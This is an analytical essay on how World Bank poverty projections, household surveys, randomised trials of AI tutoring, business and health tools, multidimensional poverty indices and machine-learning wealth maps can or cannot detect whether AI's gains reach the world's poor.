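Most countries do not survey household living standards every year. The World Bank's Poverty and Inequality Platform holds more than 2,500 sets of survey results from 172 economies, an average of about 15 per economy over several decades (World Bank, *PIP data update on March 24, 2026*, 2026).

For the years after a country's latest survey, the Bank takes the old results and scales them up. *Calculating global and regional estimates*, a chapter of its methodology handbook, gives the rule:

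projected consumption = surveyed consumption × (1 + kg₁) × (1 + kg₂) × …

Here g₁, g₂ and so on are the economy's growth rates per head in each year since the survey, and k is the pass-through rate, the fraction of that growth assumed to reach households. The Bank sets k at 0.7 if the survey measured consumption and 1 if it measured income. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, it uses growth in real GDP per head for g. In richer countries, it prefers growth in household consumption from the national accounts.

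The handbook's example is Sudan, whose last survey was in 2014. GDP per head fell by 13.5% over the next five years. With a pass-through rate of 0.7, estimated consumption falls by roughly 9.5% for every household. The estimated extreme poverty rate (at the $2.15 line then in use) therefore rises from 15.3% to 20.8% without a new survey.

Even the estimate for 2024 is partly a projection. Under the handbook's rules, a country counts as covered if it has a survey within three years, so a 2021 survey, from before ChatGPT existed, can count towards 2024. The Bank publishes a regional figure once such surveys cover half of the region's people. It used to assume that economies with no usable data had their region's average poverty rate, but it replaced that rule in September 2025, according to the World Bank's *PIP data update on September 30, 2025* (2025).

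The rule assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, which is a serious problem if AI's gains are concentrated. Suppose a country has ten people, and the four poorest consume $1.50, $2.00, $2.50 and $2.85 a day. AI then raises GDP per head by 10%, and the whole gain goes to the richest person. The Bank's rule counts this as a 7% rise in everyone's consumption. The fourth person's estimated consumption rises from $2.85 to $3.05, and the estimated poverty rate falls from 40% to 30%, although none of the four consumes more than before.

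The rule can also hide a gain among the poorest. If the poorest fifth account for 5% of the economy and AI makes them 10% better off, GDP rises by only 0.5%. The Bank would then project a 0.35% rise for everyone, including the poorest fifth.

Growth has not been equal in practice. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* finds that poorer households in sub-Saharan Africa had faster percentage growth than richer ones from 2000 to 2019, but almost no growth from 2019 to 2025. In South Asia, poorer households continued to do well. The same article reports that average consumption has risen by about 70% worldwide since 1990, but by only 10% among people in extreme poverty. This second comparison is less informative than it looks, because anyone whose consumption passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, so the average among those who remain cannot rise very far.

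A new survey eventually corrects the projection, as happened for South Asia in September 2026. Until then, the projected figures can't show whether AI's gains reached the poor, because they are calculated from an assumption about whether economic gains reach the poor.

### The gap between national accounts and surveys

The 0.7 pass-through rate exists because surveys and national accounts show different growth rates. An older edition of the World Bank's handbook cites several studies, going back to 2003, that found consumption or income had grown more slowly in surveys than in national accounts. At that time the Bank assumed that all national growth passed through to households in every country except India. Mahler and Newhouse tested alternative rules in *Changes to the Extrapolation Method for Global Poverty Estimation* by checking how well each predicted survey results it had not used.

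Household surveys and national accounts both have faults. Rich families often refuse survey interviews, and people forget some of what they buy. National accounts include goods and services that households don't pay for directly, such as those paid for by charities. In countries with weak statistics, statisticians often calculate household consumption by subtracting everything else from GDP, so the result includes the errors in all the other items.

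AI's gains could enter one source and not the other:

| Gain from AI | National accounts | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| A city family buys a subscription | Yes | Only if the family takes part and reports it |
| A company's profits rise | Yes | Only if its owners take part and spend more |
| A state school starts using an AI tutor | At cost | Usually not |
| A farmer grows and eats more grain | If crop estimates capture it | Yes |
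| A free chatbot gives useful advice | Not directly | Only if the advice raises income or consumption |

The 0.7 rate summarises past growth, much of which came from farming, factories and construction. The first gains from AI in a poor country may well be profits and subscriptions sold in cities, which appear more reliably in national accounts than in surveys. If so, less than 70% of the growth would reach surveyed households, and even less would reach poor ones.

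A new survey can also show a gain that never happened. Mahler and Tchouakam Mbouendeu point out that newer questionnaires mechanically raise measured consumption, and critics make the same complaint about India's 2022–23 survey. If a country redesigned its survey just as AI spread, the resulting increase in measured consumption could be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

### Trials of AI tutoring

A randomised trial avoids these problems by using a lottery to decide who is offered AI. If the two groups are large enough, they should otherwise be alike, so the AI probably caused any later difference between them.

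*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested English tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria. The sample was 800 first-year senior secondary students, according to *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* (Vota, 2025). For six weeks in 2024, students in the programme used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot running on GPT-4, after school.

Pupils who spent six weeks with a chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) higher than the comparison group on the researchers' test. In a typical class, a gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which using a chatbot would be expected to improve. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations on English alone and 0.21 on the ordinary end-of-term exam.

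The World Bank treats one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries. By that conversion, six weeks of tutoring in Nigeria achieved as much as a year and a half of school, mostly because pupils there learn so little in a normal year. The conversion is also imprecise. It gives 1.7 years for the gain of 0.36 standard deviations from Rori, the text-message tutor in Ghana, but the Bank elsewhere describes that gain as nearly one year.

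Other trials have had weaker results. In Türkiye, 839 high school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that withheld direct answers, or without AI. Both versions improved the students' work during practice. On a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse than those who had practised without AI, apparently because they had relied on it to do the work. The version that withheld answers largely avoided this harm but produced no clear gain.

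Restricting access to AI does not always help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of randomised studies, describes one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access had a statistically insignificant effect of 0.13. Another study tested three kinds of AI help and found no statistically significant effect on a physics exam for any of them. Those estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.21, and the highest matches the Nigerian exam result, so the physics study may have been too small to detect a moderate gain.

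The World Bank puts the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations, based on 17 estimates from six studies. Ten estimates come from the United States and only three from Ghana and Nigeria. All three are well above the average, perhaps because pupils there had less help to begin with. But the Bank warns that published results from a few small pilots may overstate the typical effect.

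### Business, farming and health

Trials that measure earnings come closer to measuring poverty. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained roughly 15–20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those with struggling businesses lost about 8–10%. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems, for which generic advice may have been useless or harmful.

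The gap can therefore widen even when the average effect is zero. If the same pattern held for poorer traders, free access to the same chatbot would increase inequality among them. Take-up can also be uneven. Björkegren and colleagues note that less educated teachers in Sierra Leone used their chatbot less.

The best evidence on farmers concerns weather forecasts. Burlig and colleagues randomly chose which of 250 villages in Telangana, India, would receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that the season would be worse than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The World Bank puts the benefits at more than half of those from large irrigation schemes. A forecast of a bad year keeps farmers from wasting money, so harvests could fall even though the farmers were better off.

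This trial measures the value of a good forecast, whether or not AI produced it. AI mainly makes forecasting cheaper. Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing power, but running one may take only a laptop, so poor countries' weather services could afford to do it.

The gains claimed for AI farming advice are larger but much less reliable. Users of Virtual Agronomist, an advice service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it, and early assessments put their profits at 2.7 to 4.7 times the previous level. But farmers chose whether to sign up, and as the World Bank acknowledges, those who did may have been better managers or had more money for fertiliser. The profit comparison also counts any improvement in weather or crop prices as an effect of the advice.

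In health care, the 0.2% of articles that measure AI's effects amount to 17 studies, according to the World Bank. All of them tested front-line tools with real staff and patients' data in poor settings. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, is a more common kind of study. It compared AI answers with those of local clinicians on questions from a set of more than 5,000 that Rwandan community health workers had asked. The AI generally did well, but good answers help patients only if health workers act on them and have the necessary medicines.

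In Kenya in 2025, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI compared 39,849 patient visits, some to clinicians who had an AI tool that flagged possible mistakes and some to clinicians who did not. Independent doctors found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

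AI that patients never see may help the poorest more, because they don't need a phone, electricity or the ability to read to benefit from it. The World Bank reports that a machine-learning tool that managed medical supplies in Sierra Leone increased access to essential medicines by 19%.

Newer evidence is still limited. In OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), Björkegren mentions a study by Fabregas and co-authors in which a chatbot improved mental health in Mexico, but says that on many such questions "we haven't seen bulletproof evidence yet". Trials are needed even for popular products. Mobile-phone loans, which use machine learning to decide who can borrow, have been in huge demand in poor countries, yet Björkegren and colleagues cite three studies that found only small effects on borrowers' welfare.

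### Were the participants poor?

None of these trials seems to have chosen people because they lived below the international poverty line. The Nigerian students attended public schools, but many of the poorest Nigerian children leave school at a younger age. The Kenyan participants owned businesses and used WhatsApp, and Penda's patients generally pay for their visits. The Telangana farmers are probably the most similar to people below the line, but only about 5% of Indians were below it in 2022–23, so most of the farmers were probably above it.

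A trial that measured the consumption of very poor households would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

households, where σ is the standard deviation of log consumption and δ is the effect. If σ is 0.6 and AI raises consumption by 5%, n is about 2,260, or more than 4,500 households in total. Choosing whole villages by lottery usually requires more, while interviewing households before the trial as well as after it reduces the number. The Nigerian trial, with 800 students, could measure a large change in test scores but would have had little chance of detecting a 5% change in family consumption.

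Any economic gains from tutoring also take years to appear. A 15-year-old who learns more English this year may earn more in the 2030s, but her family consumes no more this year.

### What trials add and what they miss

A price index gives no weight to a free tutor, but a trial can measure how much pupils learned from it. Trials can also show who gained, as the Kenyan business experiment did, and do not require putting a dollar value on a chatbot.

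Trials work less well for predicting what would happen if everyone used the technology. Suppose advice raises a few farmers' harvests by 10%. They sell the extra grain at the usual price and earn 10% more. If every farmer in the region gets the same advice and the larger supply lowers the price by 15%, each earns

1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935

times as much as before, a loss of 6.5%. Families who buy grain gain from the lower price, including many of the rural poor. A small trial would find the 10% and miss both of the other effects, which price data and surveys would pick up.

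A shop that follows good advice may also take customers from the shop next door. That loss doesn't appear in the results if the neighbour is outside the trial, and it makes the advice look more effective than it was if the neighbour is in the comparison group. Farmers outside the programme can also benefit by hearing the forecast from a cousin in another village, which makes the forecast look less valuable than it is.

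A six-week tutoring trial is also too short to show whether human tutors lose work. The World Bank finds, using labour-market data rather than trials, that ChatGPT has displaced far fewer jobs in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. It also warns that AI screening may send more patients to hospitals that are already full. A trial that counted only the patients screened would look successful even if this happened.

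### Measures that do not use money

If consumption is slow to change, researchers could look at schooling, health and housing instead. The best-known measure that does this is the United Nations Development Programme's global multidimensional poverty index. Its standard form has ten indicators in three areas. Health and education have two indicators each, and each indicator is worth one-sixth of the total. Living standards have six, worth one-eighteenth each: cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, and assets such as a phone or a bicycle. People count as poor if their household falls short on indicators worth at least a third of the total. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average weighted share of indicators on which they fall short.

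A family with no electricity, clean cooking fuel, adequate toilet or solid floor, and in which nobody has completed six years of school, scores 4/18 + 1/6, or 39%, and counts as poor. If the family gets electricity from a solar panel, its score falls to exactly a third, and it still counts as poor. If instead a daughter finishes her sixth year of school, the score falls to 22% and the family no longer counts as poor.

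An AI tutor that persuaded a student to stay in school could change the index, but one that taught her twice as much in the same years would not, because the index counts years of schooling and attendance, not learning. More expensive phones could also change the index, since a phone is one of the assets it counts. The index avoids the difficulties with deflators and PPPs, but it is insensitive to much of what AI might do for the poor.

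The global poverty index rose in October 2026 for the first time since its creation in 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). By its measure, 1.2 billion people were in acute poverty, 51.5 million more than a year earlier. Population growth contributed to the increase, and 33 countries reduced their poverty rates. The rise is not evidence that AI has failed the poor, because the index combines surveys from different years, some from before chatbots were widely used.

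### Maps made by machine learning

AI might also help to measure poverty between surveys. Researchers train a model on places where a survey has recorded households' wealth, then use it to estimate wealth elsewhere from satellite images and phone data. The Facebook study used a map made this way to compare richer and poorer areas.

Such data vary widely in how well they identify poor people. In Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used phone records and satellite images to decide who should receive emergency cash. This method missed 4–21% fewer of the poor than choosing recipients by area would have. In Bangladesh, researchers used a model with more than 1,500 features of phone records to look for the poorest 21% of households. The model found 32% of them, while a conventional survey of households' possessions found 52% and random selection would have found 21%. The researchers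 could not match about 6% of households to any phone records.

Estimating the wealth of areas is easier than estimating the wealth of individual households, because household errors partly cancel out. But imperfect predictions tend to be closer to the average than the true values are, so the poorest villages will usually look less poor than they are. If a well-calibrated model explains half of the variance in wealth between villages, its estimates will be only about 70% as spread out as the true values (the square root of 0.5 is 0.71).

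Measuring change is harder still. A model is fitted to the relationship between wealth and roofs, roads and phone use in the year of the survey, and AI could change that relationship. If expensive memory chips make families put off buying a phone, a model based on phone records may show them becoming poorer, even if they eat as well as before. It may also show people becoming richer because cheap chatbots lead them to use more data. A farm that earns 5% more thanks to a better forecast may look the same in satellite images for years.
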